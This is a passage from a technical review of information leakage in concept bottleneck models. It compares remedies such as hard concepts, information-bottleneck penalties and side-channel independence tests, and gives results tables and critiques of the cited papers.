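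Corrections take extra work because a user may correct a concept that comes late in the order. The model fixes the corrected values, samples the others, and weights each sample by how probable it makes the corrections. If the user enters "scales: yes", samples with fur get a weight of zero, so the correction also changes the prediction for fur, which comes earlier in the order.

Havasi and colleagues tested this on the birds and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early-warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe hypotension", which adds three points to the score. Both concept lists were complete. Concept accuracy here is the share of cases in which a model got every concept right at once, a much stricter standard than the usual average:

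| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: task accuracy | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

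The autoregressive model had the most accurate concepts on both tasks and roughly matched the best soft models on the answers. It also responded best to corrections, while the jointly trained soft models got worse as corrections accumulated. The most striking case of leakage is the soft model with λ = 0.01, which named 82% of the birds correctly but almost never got a full list of concepts right.

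Not all of the gap between hard and soft models comes from leakage. The soft independent model and the plain hard model train their encoders on the same objective, with no influence from the task. Their concept accuracy is identical on the hospital data, as it should be, but differs by 20 points on the bird data, probably because Havasi and colleagues trained the soft bird models for 60 passes through the data and the hard one for 150. The hard bird models also used a small neural network as their label predictor, while the soft ones used a linear layer. The hospital results are a fairer comparison, and they show a real but small advantage for the autoregressive model.

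On the bird data, the autoregressive model got all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of the birds, almost the same as its species accuracy of 81.7%. Because the concept labels describe the species, an encoder that takes account of earlier concepts can learn the 200 patterns and in effect choose a species before the label predictor runs. As with the soft bird encoders, the formal definition doesn't count this as leakage.

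Training also takes longer with this method. Based on the reported times, the autoregressive bird model took about four and a half hours, compared with under an hour for a soft one.

### Keeping the uncertainty

Thresholding also discards how sure the encoder is. A score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 both become a yes. Lockhart and colleagues tried to preserve this information without reintroducing the leak. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random set of the network's units for each prediction. They ran the encoder many times on the same image, thresholded every prediction, and passed on the share that were yes.

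Tests of the method used clusters of artificial points. In one dataset, the concept was easy to predict but had nothing to do with the answer, so any accuracy above 50% had to come from leakage. In another, called overlapping blobs, the points with one answer lay where the two concept values overlapped, so the model's uncertainty about the concept was a clue to the answer.

| Data | Soft | Hard | Hard, averaged over dropout | Soft, averaged over dropout |
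|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant concept | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% | 83.7% |
| Overlapping blobs | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Digits without 3s and 4s | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 64.9% |

Averaging the hard predictions recovered most of the accuracy on the overlapping blobs but did not improve it on the other two datasets. Averaging the soft predictions over dropout left nearly all of the leak, so each prediction has to become a yes or no before averaging.

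Lockhart and colleagues conclude that their scores contain no leaked information, but the results support a weaker claim. A share of yes votes is still a number between 0 and 1, and it varies with distance from the boundary, though only for images close enough that some votes change. If dropout occasionally changed the vote to "no" for a charcoal wing but never for a jet-black one, the shares would again separate species A from B.

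The 95.2% is leakage by the formal definition, because the true concept carries almost no information about the answer in that dataset. Lockhart and colleagues treat it as legitimate because it reflects real uncertainty. This is reasonable, since a person can understand "the model isn't sure about this concept" but not the difference between 0.97 and 0.99. The formal definition therefore counts as leakage some information that a user might want.

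### A fixed table of concepts and classes

In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) interpret the random-hyperplane result as proof that hard concepts leak too. They designed a model called SupCBM to prevent this leakage. (This is not the group that built the concept layer into Llama 3.)

SupCBM has a two-level list of concepts. GPT-4 names five visible parts for each class, such as a fish's tail, and then six descriptions of each part, such as "fan tail" for a goldfish or "veil tail" for a betta. A fixed table records which concepts belong to which class. The model has no trained label predictor. It adds up the scores of each class's concepts and picks the class with the highest total:

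l_j = Σᵢ cᵢ · Iᵢⱼ,

where cᵢ is the score of concept i, and Iᵢⱼ is 1 if the concept belongs to class j and 0 otherwise.

This does stop the original cat-and-dog code from working. If "fur" and "tail" belong to both animals, their scores add equally to both totals, so the difference between the two scores has no effect. Only concepts that belong to just one class can separate the two.

But those concepts can still leak. Despite the paper's title, cᵢ is a probability, not a yes or no. The task loss also trains the encoder directly, and each training image gets concept labels only from the list for its true class, so the labels depend on the answer. An encoder that recognises a goldfish by its colour can therefore lower its training loss by raising the score for "fan tail", whether or not the tail is visible. SupCBM scored 85.98% on the birds, compared with 86.41% for a classifier that used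 the image features directly, and it slightly outperformed that classifier on two sets of everyday images. Those are good results, but we would expect them if the concept scores could carry information about the class.

Sun and colleagues tested for leakage by deleting the most important concepts and measuring how fast accuracy fell. They reasoned that a leaky model spreads its information across many concepts and so loses accuracy slowly. A linear model built on random concepts kept about 90% accuracy on a set of flower photographs after losing its top tenth, while SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest. But the test measures how concentrated the information is, not whether it leaked. The four-species model has a single leaky concept, and deleting it would reduce accuracy to chance, so the test would show no leakage.

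### The price when concepts are missing

A hard model that doesn't leak can only be as accurate as its concepts allow, so it loses any accuracy the soft model gained from information outside them. In the three-number task with one concept withheld, the limit is 75%, while the leaky soft model was over 90% accurate. When Havasi and colleagues withheld groups of concepts, their autoregressive model was less accurate than the jointly trained soft one, so they added a side channel. In a comparison by Almudévar and colleagues, two hard variants scored about 24% on a task with missing concepts, compared with 99.9% for a standard CBM.

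Soft models also lose accuracy if their training limits leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga shortened the list of bird concepts step by step and found that independently trained soft models lost more accuracy than those whose training lets more task information through.

Designers can still learn from the loss in accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest training the model with soft concepts and with hard ones, then comparing the two. If soft concepts predict the answer much better, the list may be irrelevant to the task, as with "is a 4" and "is a 5", or it may need finer distinctions that an expert could supply. In the four-species example, the designers would learn from the drop in accuracy that "black wings" isn't enough. Replacing it with "jet-black wings" and "charcoal wings" would recover part of the lost accuracy through named concepts.

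## Can training remove the extra information?

Yes-or-no concepts limit leakage by discarding detail after the encoder has produced it. The alternative is to keep the decimal scores but train the encoder to put no extra information in them. Standard training rewards the encoder for capturing each concept in its score, so several groups have added a penalty for including anything else.

### Predicting the score from its concept

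These penalties come from the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. It holds that a good summary of some data keeps as much information as possible about the thing you want to predict, and as little as possible about everything else. In the minimal CBM, Almudévar and colleagues apply this to each concept separately. They write Z_j for the score of concept j and C_j for its true value, and they penalise

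I(Z_j;X|C_j),

which is how much the score still reveals about the image to someone who already knows the true concept.

This is too hard to compute exactly, so they use an upper limit. If a score contains only its concept, anyone who knows the concept can predict the score. They therefore compare p(z_j|x), the scores the encoder produces for this image, with q(z_j|c_j), a prediction made from the concept alone:

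I(Z_j;X|C_j) ≤ E[ D( p(z_j|x) ‖ q(z_j|c_j) ) ].

E is the average over the data. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Almudévar and colleagues make both distributions bell curves. The encoder outputs a number f_j(x), and training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The prediction is a bell curve of the same width, centred on a fixed target g(c_j), which is +3 for yes and −3 for no. For two such curves, D = ½(f_j(x) − g(c_j))². The penalty is therefore just a squared error, and the training loss becomes

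L_Y + β·L_C + γ·Σ_j (f_j(x) − g(c_j))²,

where β and γ set the weight of the concept loss and the penalty.

Suppose the encoder gives jet-black wings a score of 4 and charcoal wings a score of 2. Each is 1 away from the target of 3, so the score can contain at most ½ × 1² = 0.5 natural units, or 0.72 bits, of information beyond its label. If the penalty pulls the two values to 3.1 and 2.9, the limit falls to 0.007 bits. The noise is essential because the label predictor can no longer amplify a tiny difference between scores, as it could in the cat-and-dog code, without amplifying the noise too. Small leaks can still add up, since 112 scores with 0.007 bits each could contain about 0.8 bits in total.

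Fixed targets also make interventions simpler, because a user who corrects a concept can enter +3 or −3 without estimating a suitable value from the training scores.

### What the penalty removed

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some task-relevant facts out of the concept list. They then measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those facts for someone who already knew the true concepts. Each cell below gives that reduction, then the task accuracy.

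| Dataset | Standard CBM | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 28.1% / 99.9% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.0% / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (drawn rooms) | 18.1% / 100.0% | 2.5% / 100.0% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 0.0% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 17.6% / 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.8% / 77.4% | 2.4% / 73.5% |
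| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% / 91.1% | 1.0% / 90.6% | 0.9% / 90.1% | 0.7% / 88.7% |

In the MPI3D task, the model must name the shape of an object on a robot arm. The concepts are the object's colour and size, the camera height and the background colour. The withheld fact is the object's horizontal position. None of the four concepts describes shape, yet the standard CBM named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%, close to the hard models' 24.2%.

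Every model got all the concepts right on this dataset, so worse concept detection can't explain the fall in accuracy. About 75 points of the original accuracy must have come from information that the concept labels don't account for. A reviewer who saw only the 99.9% accuracy would have credited it to colour, size, camera height and background.

The Shapes3D results show that checking the scores for withheld facts is an incomplete test of leakage. With the weak penalty, the scores contained little about the withheld floor and wall colours, but the model still named every shape correctly, even though its concepts alone seem to support only about 30% accuracy. The encoder receives the whole picture, including the shape, so the scores almost certainly carried the shape itself, which this test doesn't measure. The drop in accuracy is a better guide to how much of the leak a penalty has removed.

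On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed very little. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that photographs with a lot of variation need a more capable encoder, and theirs had only two convolutional layers. But the largest γ they tried was 0.5, compared with 5 on MPI3D, so the experiment doesn't show what a heavier penalty would do.

The squared error also has a weakness when the encoder can't tell whether a concept is present, because the score that minimises it is the average target given the image. Among the ducks and gulls whose wet feathers are too small to see, 60% of the ducks and 40% of the gulls are wet. If the penalty dominates training, the best score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.6 for a duck and −0.6 for a gull. Even with the noise, those scores separate ducks from gulls about 73% of the time, compared with 60% for the true concept. This may matter on CIFAR-10, where concept accuracy was only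 about 85%.

On CUB, the concepts came from 12 of the 27 attribute groups, chosen at random. The withheld information fell by about a third, but the differences are close to the variation between runs. The species-wide labels also limit what the penalty can achieve, because it pulls "striped breast" towards +3 even for a bird photographed from behind.

Concept accuracy barely changed on the three photograph datasets, falling by at most half a point. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, models with a weak or medium penalty also responded best when users corrected only some of the concepts. A designer can't choose γ by measuring withheld facts, because in practice nobody has labels for them. Almudévar and colleagues propose using the oracle impurity score instead, which they found ranked the models in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90.

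### Penalising everything about the image

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise I(X;Ĉ), all the information that the scores contain about the image. This includes the concept itself, so other terms have to protect it. Their objective is to maximise

I(F;Ĉ) + I(Ĉ;Y) − β·I(X;Ĉ),

where F is the encoder's internal features. In training, the usual concept and task losses stand in for the first two terms.

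To estimate the third term, they have the model predict a mean and a spread for each concept and draw a random score from that distribution. They then compare how likely this score is for the current image and for other images. A score that is much more likely for the current image reveals a lot about that image.

The second term is a problem because it rewards any information about the answer, whether or not the concept accounts for it. Galliamov and colleagues used β = 0.5, so one leaked bit about the species adds 1 to the objective and the penalty subtracts only 0.5. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9, and a leak that helps with the answer still increases the objective at all of them, so the penalty mainly discourages information that is useless for the task.

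Galliamov and colleagues trained models with a penalty meant to reduce information about the image. In a jointly trained soft CBM on the bird data, species accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 72.6% with the penalty, and the oracle impurity score fell from 4.69 to 2.00, but the estimated information about the image rose. They think the standard model discards useful detail that theirs keeps. In a concept embedding model trained with interventions, the information fell as intended, and the impurity score fell from 8.74 to 6.07.

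The impurity score measures only what the concept scores reveal about concepts, so the drop is decent evidence of less interconcept leakage but little evidence about surplus information on the species. After the researchers removed the most informative half of the concepts, the soft CBM's impurity score was 13.23 with the penalty and 16.29 without it, so most of the impurity remained. Independently trained hard models barely changed.

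The penalty also may not have caused the improvement. Species accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% for every β they tried, and they called that comparison inconclusive. Unlike the ordinary models, the penalised ones also have random noise in the concept layer, which can limit leakage by itself. The leakage results on other datasets deserve less weight because, for two designs, the unpenalised figures on AwA2 match those on CUB to the last digit, including the standard deviations. This is probably a copying error.

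### Training against the leakage score

A more direct method is to measure the leak during training and minimise it. Moreau and colleagues turned the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) into a loss:

L_leak = [ (I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)) / H(y) ]².

Their bell-curve estimate suits this because it changes smoothly with the score, whereas bins would usually give gradient descent no signal. They gradually increase the weight of the loss from zero so that the encoder can learn the concepts first.

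They also replaced the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each pairing of a concept with an answer and adds up the results. As the exactly-one-of-two example showed, an encoder may distort its scores to make up for a label predictor that is too simple. The curves reduce the need for this distortion, and people can still plot and read them.

On news articles with pictures, adding the leakage loss cut CTL by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Switching to the curves cut CTL by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145, and halved the error in the concept scores. Interconcept leakage also fell, although neither change targets it directly. For example, early in training, the scores for the concept "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, where athletics should hardly matter. By the end, they were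 nearly the same.

These reductions are large, but Moreau and colleagues evaluated the model on the same measure they trained it to lower. CTL misses some kinds of leak, and training to lower it can shift leakage into those kinds. In their main test on the news articles, the average CTL was 0.005, but the model had 195 concepts. If the leaks didn't overlap, they could add up to 0.98 of the information needed for the answer. Squaring makes this more likely because it penalises many small leaks much less than one large one.

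The square also penalises a score that reveals too little about the answer. Training could lower the loss by making an inaccurate score match its concept better, but it could do so just as well by making the score leak something else about the answer.

The intervention results are useful here because the model didn't train on them. Of the four designs that Moreau and colleagues compared, only theirs kept gaining accuracy as the corrections accumulated. With 15 bird species and the larger CLIP encoder, its CTL was worse than an independently trained model's (0.045 compared with 0.025), but it classified more of the birds correctly (85.3% compared with 72.3%).

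### Why enough random concepts rebuild the image

All three methods train on a target value for every concept on every image. The minimal CBM and the leakage loss use these targets in the penalty itself, while Galliamov and colleagues use them only in the ordinary concept loss. The targets don't have to come from people. For CIFAR-10, Almudévar and colleagues used concepts that GPT-3 proposed and CLIP labelled, and Moreau and colleagues mostly used similarity scores from other models. Many designs with hundreds of concepts have no separate labels and use CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's name as the score. These designs have no true value to subtract, so designers have looked for other ways to limit leakage.

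The basic problem is algebraic. Suppose CLIP described an image with just two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and two arbitrary concepts had the scores

s₁ = z₁ + 2z₂ and s₂ = 3z₁ − z₂.

Then z₁ = (s₁ + 2s₂)/7 and z₂ = (3s₁ − s₂)/7, so the two scores contain the whole description, whatever the concepts are named. A common version of CLIP uses 512 numbers, and all of them could be recovered from the scores for 512 concepts pointing in different directions.

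In *Concept Flow Models*, a concept bottleneck model with 64 random dictionary phrases as its concepts classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.6% for a classifier that used the CLIP features directly.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) traces the same fault to models whose two halves are both linear. If W_c turns image features h into concept scores and W_f turns the scores into an answer, the model computes W_f(W_c·h) = (W_f·W_c)·h. This is a single linear classifier on the features, and with enough concepts it can be any linear classifier. Such models scored over 85% on 100 classes of everyday images when their concepts were terms from Roman law, and did equally well when the concepts were random strings such as "hboxpfschan".

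Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step inside the concept encoder so that the two halves no longer merge into one. Accuracy with irrelevant concepts fell by roughly 25 points but stayed far above the 1% expected from guessing. The change makes a bad concept list easier to notice, but it doesn't stop scores for good concepts from leaking. To recover lost accuracy, they also trained the label predictor to imitate a classifier with access to all the features. They warn that the resulting models need to be checked for leakage.

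### Using fewer concepts for each answer

Another remedy is to limit how many scores can affect an answer. Srivastava and colleagues (2024), who designed the VLG-CBM model, introduced a measure called the number of effective concepts, the average number of concepts a model uses to predict each class. They recommend keeping it at around 5, according to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026). One earlier design used about 50 concepts per class on CIFAR-10.

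With five scores, a class total depends on at most five coordinates of the image, so the image can no longer be rebuilt from random concepts. Five contributions are also few enough for a person to read. But the limit only reduces how much information can leak, because each score can still leak some, as happens in the four-species model with only one concept.

*Concept Flow Models* keeps a large list of concepts but divides it among the branches of a decision tree. To classify a cat, the model first separates animals from vehicles, using concepts such as "fur texture", then narrows the group of animals until it reaches the cat. It multiplies the probabilities along the path. Concepts about vehicles therefore don't affect the choice between a cat and a dog, whereas an ordinary CBM used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to recognise a cat.

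Both designs used the same number of concepts in the tests, 60 for CIFAR-10 and 400 for the birds. The ordinary CBM was LaBo, which also gets its concepts from a language model.

| Dataset and model | Effective concepts | Accuracy with random concepts | Accuracy with relevant concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary CBM | 58 | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, tree | 7 | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CUB, ordinary CBM | 358 | 52.2% | 65.1% |
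| CUB, tree | 109 | 47.1% | 65.7% |

On CIFAR-10, relevant concepts improved the ordinary CBM by less than 2 points and the tree by 15. The tree is clearly better at exposing useless concepts there, but its advantage is much smaller on the birds. When each of the tree's four decision points got as many random concepts as the whole ordinary CBM, the two performed about equally. So the protection comes from having few concepts per decision, and a designer who enlarges the list will lose it. These tests also measure leakage only indirectly, through accuracy. The tree sometimes reported concepts that weren't in the picture, such as "orange streaks" on a belted kingfisher.

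Bénard and colleagues focus on choosing the right few concepts. The effect of a concept score on the answer often rises sharply around some value and is flat elsewhere. A linear label predictor can't fit that curve, so it compensates by using other concepts whose scores happen to correlate. On satellite images, one linear model counted "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for a sea or lake. Their model instead fits a large set of small decision trees to the scores, then uses the Hoeffding decomposition to rewrite the result as a sum of curves, usually one per concept.

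They prove that, in the exact decomposition, a concept contributes nothing if its score adds no information about the answer once the relevant scores are known. To test this, they added irrelevant concepts whose scores mixed noise with the scores of real concepts. With an average of five concepts per class, linear models selected 42% to 78% of these added concepts, depending on the dataset. The new model selected under 4% on five of the six datasets and 24% on the bird dataset, which has only about 30 images per species. It was more accurate than the linear model (60.5% against 41.2%) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but less accurate on the bird dataset (40.4% against 44.1%).

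The proof assumes that every combination of concept scores can occur, which is doubtful for mutually exclusive concepts like fur and scales. It also defines relevance statistically, so if the exact value of the "black wings" score reveals the species and no other score provides that information, the score counts as relevant and the model keeps it. The method can therefore discard scores that only copy information from other concepts, but it can't detect a score that leaks something new about the answer. Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that concepts-task leakage may still occur.

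## What do tests of side channels show?

Removing leakage usually lowers accuracy when concepts are missing, so many designers add a side channel, an explicit path that carries unlabelled information from the image to the label predictor alongside the concepts. Some papers call it a residual. In the four-species example, the side channel can supply the bit that "black wings" leaves out.

Leakage would put that bit in the decimals of the wing score, mixed with the information about wings. With a side channel, the concepts can stay yes-or-no values, and the designer knows where the unlabelled information is and can switch it off. But the architecture doesn't show how much the model relies on the side channel. A label predictor that receives both inputs could ignore the concepts and still be accurate. A low leakage score doesn't rule this out, since the energy-based model that Skirzyński and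 colleagues tested scored near zero while predicting from the image.

Havasi and colleagues added a side channel to their hard autoregressive model and trained it with only some of the concept groups. The side channel had 20 unlabelled yes-or-no units for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. The model matched the accuracy of a jointly trained soft model with the same concepts when the side channel was on, and did as well as a hard model without one when it was off. This suggests that the side channel carried roughly the information that the soft scores would have leaked.

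### A general model

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that the existing designs share three parts. A concept encoder computes concepts c from the image x, a side-channel predictor computes z from the same image, and a label predictor computes the answer from both:

p(y|x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z).

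The sum covers every combination of concept values and side-channel values. In many designs the networks output a single c and a single z for each image, so the sum has one term and the label predictor runs once. Debot and Marra tested five designs:

| Design | What the side channel carries | Label predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | A vector | Neural network |
| Linear residual model | A vector | Linear layer |
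| Concept embedding model | Two vectors per concept | Neural network |
| Deep concept reasoner | A logic rule written for this image | The rule, applied to the concepts |
| Concept memory reasoner | A choice from a learned list of rules | The chosen rule, applied to the concepts |

Parisini and colleagues called the extra information in a concept embedding model's vectors leakage. Debot and Marra count the vectors as a side channel because only the probabilities have labels.

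They also distinguish two meanings of "interpretable". A model has an interpretable function if a person can follow how it turns its inputs into an answer, as with a linear layer or a short list of rules. It has interpretable representations if the inputs themselves mean something to a person. If a linear layer puts all its weight on one side-channel unit that already encodes the answer, anyone can read the weights, but they only show that the answer came from "unit z". A deep network that receives only clean concepts has meaningful inputs, but nobody can follow what it does with them.

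### Replacing the side channel

Their test measures how far a model's answers depend on the unlabelled input:

1. Run the model normally on each test image and record its answer.
2. Replace the side channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training set. Leave the concept values alone.
3. Run the label predictor again and record the new answer.
4. Count how often the two answers agree.

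The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of answers that agree between the two runs. In the second run, only the concepts can make the answer vary from one image to the next.

Suppose the four-species model uses its side channel to tell A from B and C from D, and is always right. If the side channel is set to a constant, the model might answer A for every black-winged bird and C for every other bird. Its answers would then match the original ones only for A and C, so the score would be 50%.

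A score from a sample of images is only an estimate. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error:

P(|estimate − true score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²),

where n is the number of images. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.043 for 1,000 images. They give the example of a 60% score on 1,000 images and put the 95% interval at 58% to 62%. By their own formula it runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%, and a margin of 2 points would take about 4,600 images.

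A high score limits how much accuracy the side channel can add. If the two runs give the same answer on 90% of images, their accuracies can't differ by more than 10 points. However, a model that labels 80% of faces "young" in the first run and all of them "young" in the second scores 80%, even though its concepts had no effect on the answers in the second run. A reviewer should therefore compare the score with what a constant answer would get. The score also doesn't reflect changes in confidence that leave the answer the same.

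### Models trained for accuracy

Debot and Marra ran the test on two tasks. In CelebA, the models predicted whether annotators had marked a face as male, young or attractive, using the other facial attributes as concepts. Those attributes don't fully determine the answers. In MNIST-Addition, the models saw two handwritten digits and predicted their sum. The concepts recorded which digit was in each image, which is enough to determine the sum.

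Models trained only for accuracy had low scores. This is unsurprising on CelebA, but it also happened on the digit sums, even when the label predictor was a neural network that could have learned to add from the concepts alone. The ordinary task loss does not favor using the concepts, because a correct answer lowers the loss equally whether the model gets it from the concepts or the side channel.

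The solution they propose is to penalise the difference between the two runs. Training then minimises

L_Y + α·L_C + β·D(normal answer, answer with the side channel replaced),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of answer probabilities are, and β sets the price of using the side channel. The model also learns the replacement value during training.

With the penalty, the models with neural label predictors added digits accurately and hardly used the side channel. On CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete, designers could choose how much accuracy to give up. The loss was sometimes tiny, as with the best linear residual model, which got 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it.

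The penalty also changed which inputs had the largest weights in that linear model. For "young", many of these were unlabelled units such as "z11" without the penalty, whereas the largest weights with it belonged to concepts such as "gray hair". The weights are weaker evidence than the score because a side-channel unit has no fixed scale. Doubling its values and halving its weight would leave every answer the same.

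The comparison between penalised and unpenalised models is slightly uneven. The penalised models were trained with their replacement values. For unpenalised models with vector side channels, Debot and Marra used the average vector as the replacement, which the label predictor may never have received in training. Some answers may have changed because the input was unfamiliar, so the low scores could overstate how much those models relied on the side channel.

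Two earlier remedies raised the score by less. One switches off the whole side channel at random during training, and the other trains part of the label predictor to predict from the concepts alone. Both encourage a model to use its concepts, but a model that uses them heavily can still depend on the side channel for many predictions.

### Side channels and corrections

Galliamov and colleagues state that a side channel makes interventions less useful, but Havasi and colleagues found almost no loss. On the hospital records, corrections worked exactly as well as in a model trained on every concept, and on the bird data they were weaker only with one or two concept groups.

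How much a model relies on its concepts rather than its side channel probably explains much of the difference in how well it responds to corrections. Debot and Marra found that their penalty made models respond better. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a similar pattern for CREAM, a design that randomly switches off its side channel during training. The more CREAM relied on its concepts, the more accuracy it gained from each correction. Training with random corrections may also help, as Espinosa Zarlenga found with concept embedding models.

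A correction usually changes the concept but not the side channel. If the encoder mispredicted a bird's wings because it misidentified the species, the side channel may still indicate the wrong species after the user corrects the wings. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses this by modelling the concepts and the side channel jointly, so that correcting a concept also updates the side channel.

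### Why a complete list may not be enough

A simple label predictor can need a side channel even when no concept is missing. Debot and Marra illustrate this with the exclusive-or rule, which gives yes when exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear layer can't express this rule from the concepts alone, but it can if the side channel supplies two extra units, "only the first is true" and "only the second is true". The layer can then answer yes whenever either unit is on.

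Suppose all four combinations of the two concepts are equally common. Each extra unit is then on a quarter of the time, so the test replaces both with 0.25. A layer that uses only these units now gives the same answer for every input, which matches its earlier answers half the time. A model can score 75% if it uses the concepts as far as possible and adds a single extra unit, "both are true", to correct the one case they get wrong. This is the highest score possible for a linear model that always gets the rule right, because a linear layer with only the two concepts gets at most three of the four combinations right.

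On the digit sums, models with linear label predictors were again accurate only when they depended on the side channel. The concept memory reasoner should have avoided this problem, since a long enough list of rules can express addition, but it didn't learn suitable rules. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, its accuracy and score both became nearly perfect.

A low score can therefore mean that the list needs more concepts or that the label predictor is too simple. Replacing a linear layer with a neural network may make the representations more interpretable but the function less interpretable.

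Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) proposed keeping information about the concepts out of the side channel. The exclusive-or case also counts against this remedy, because the side channel there contains only information about the concepts, and the linear layer needs it. Debot and Marra add that this separation doesn't guarantee that a model relies on its concepts, because unrelated information in the side channel can still decide the answer. The separation isn't necessary for that reliance either, since a model can ignore its side channel whatever it contains.

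### The completeness score

Havasi and colleagues had earlier proposed a measure that sounds similar but answers a different question. Their completeness score is

C = I(y;c) / I(y;c,x),

the share of the available information about the answer that the true concepts contain. In the four-species example, "black wings" gives 1 bit and the concept and photograph together give 2, so C = 0.5.

To estimate it, they train a small network to guess the side channel's values from the concepts alone, then compare how well the model predicts the answer with the guessed values and with the real ones. On the bird photographs, the estimate rose to 1 as they added concept groups. Accuracy from the true concepts kept rising after that, because some concepts, such as belly colour, aren't always visible in the photograph.

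In the exclusive-or example, the completeness score C is 1 because the two concepts determine the answer, yet the linear model may get every answer through its side channel. Designers can use C to check whether the concept list is sufficient, but reviewers need the SIS to see whether the model's answers require anything beyond those concepts.

The estimate of C can also be too high. If the label predictor ignores the side channel, the real and guessed values produce the same predictions, so the formula gives 1 however many concepts the list leaves out. A designer who wants to know whether concepts are missing should therefore estimate C on a model that uses its side channel freely.

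### Shares of importance

Other groups report what share of a prediction comes from the concepts. The CREAM paper calls its measure concept channel importance. It uses Shapley values, which credit each input with the average of how much it lowers the loss alone and when added to the other input. Concept channel importance is the concepts' share of the total credit, and the paper recommends keeping it above 0.5.

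One of its test sets contains pictures of clothing in ten classes, with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". The concepts can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover, for example, and a model using only the true concepts can reach at most 60% accuracy. CREAM reached 92.4%, with a concept importance of 0.80. But shuffling the side-channel values between pictures lowered its accuracy by about 35 points. The side channel therefore determined at least a third of the answers, even though the model comfortably passed the recommended threshold.

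Madsen and colleagues calculate a different share for their language model, Steerling-8B. Its logit for each possible next word is the sum of contributions from the named concepts, a larger set of unlabelled "unknown concepts", and a residual. They add up the absolute sizes of these contributions and report that the two kinds of concept supply 87.6% of the total. Debot and Marra's definition places the unknown concepts in the side channel too, so this figure doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute.

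The concepts can also supply a large share of a word's logit without determining which word the model predicts. Suppose the concepts add 10 to the logits of both "cat" and "dog", and the residual adds 1 to "cat" only. The concepts supply 91% of the logit for "cat", but "cat" scores higher than "dog" only because of the residual. Removing the residual would raise the reported share to 100% by construction. Madsen and colleagues kept it because removing it made the model noticeably less capable.

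### When the scores take over

The SIS test leaves the concept scores in place, so it treats everything in them as legitimate. Debot and Marra say in a footnote that this assumes the designer has dealt with leakage. An ordinary CBM has no side channel to replace, so it would score 100% on the test however much it leaked. On the clothing pictures, a soft CBM without a side channel reached 91.2% accuracy, about 31 points more than the true concepts allow. Two hard models without a side channel reached 52% and 58%.

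This suggests that the penalty could backfire. It discourages use of the side channel, but not the storage of extra information in the decimals of the concept scores. If the scores are soft and the task loss can reach the concept encoder, training could move the bit that separates species A from B out of the side channel and into the score for "black wings". The SIS would rise from 50% to 100% with no loss of accuracy, but the model would be harder to inspect because the unlabelled information would now be inside a score labelled as a concept.

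That is an inference, and Debot and Marra's experiments don't test it. They rounded every concept to yes or no and stopped the task loss from reaching the encoder through the concepts, which blocks the easiest route for leakage. But they trained their label predictors on predicted concepts, so the predictors could still have learned to use regular mistakes in those concepts. Madsen and colleagues describe the same pressure in Steerling-8B, where the language-modelling loss can push extra information into the named concepts. To limit this, they replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones throughout early pretraining and about half the time later.

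A reviewer can look for this shift by replacing the side channel while correcting every concept. In the four-species model, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%, which would expose the bit hidden in the wing score.

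## Is some leakage harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks removing leakage is the wrong aim for most real tasks, although most researchers who study leakage want to remove it. A model with missing concepts needs extra information to be accurate, and people can still correct it usefully if its designer controls where that information goes.

### The case for keeping some leakage

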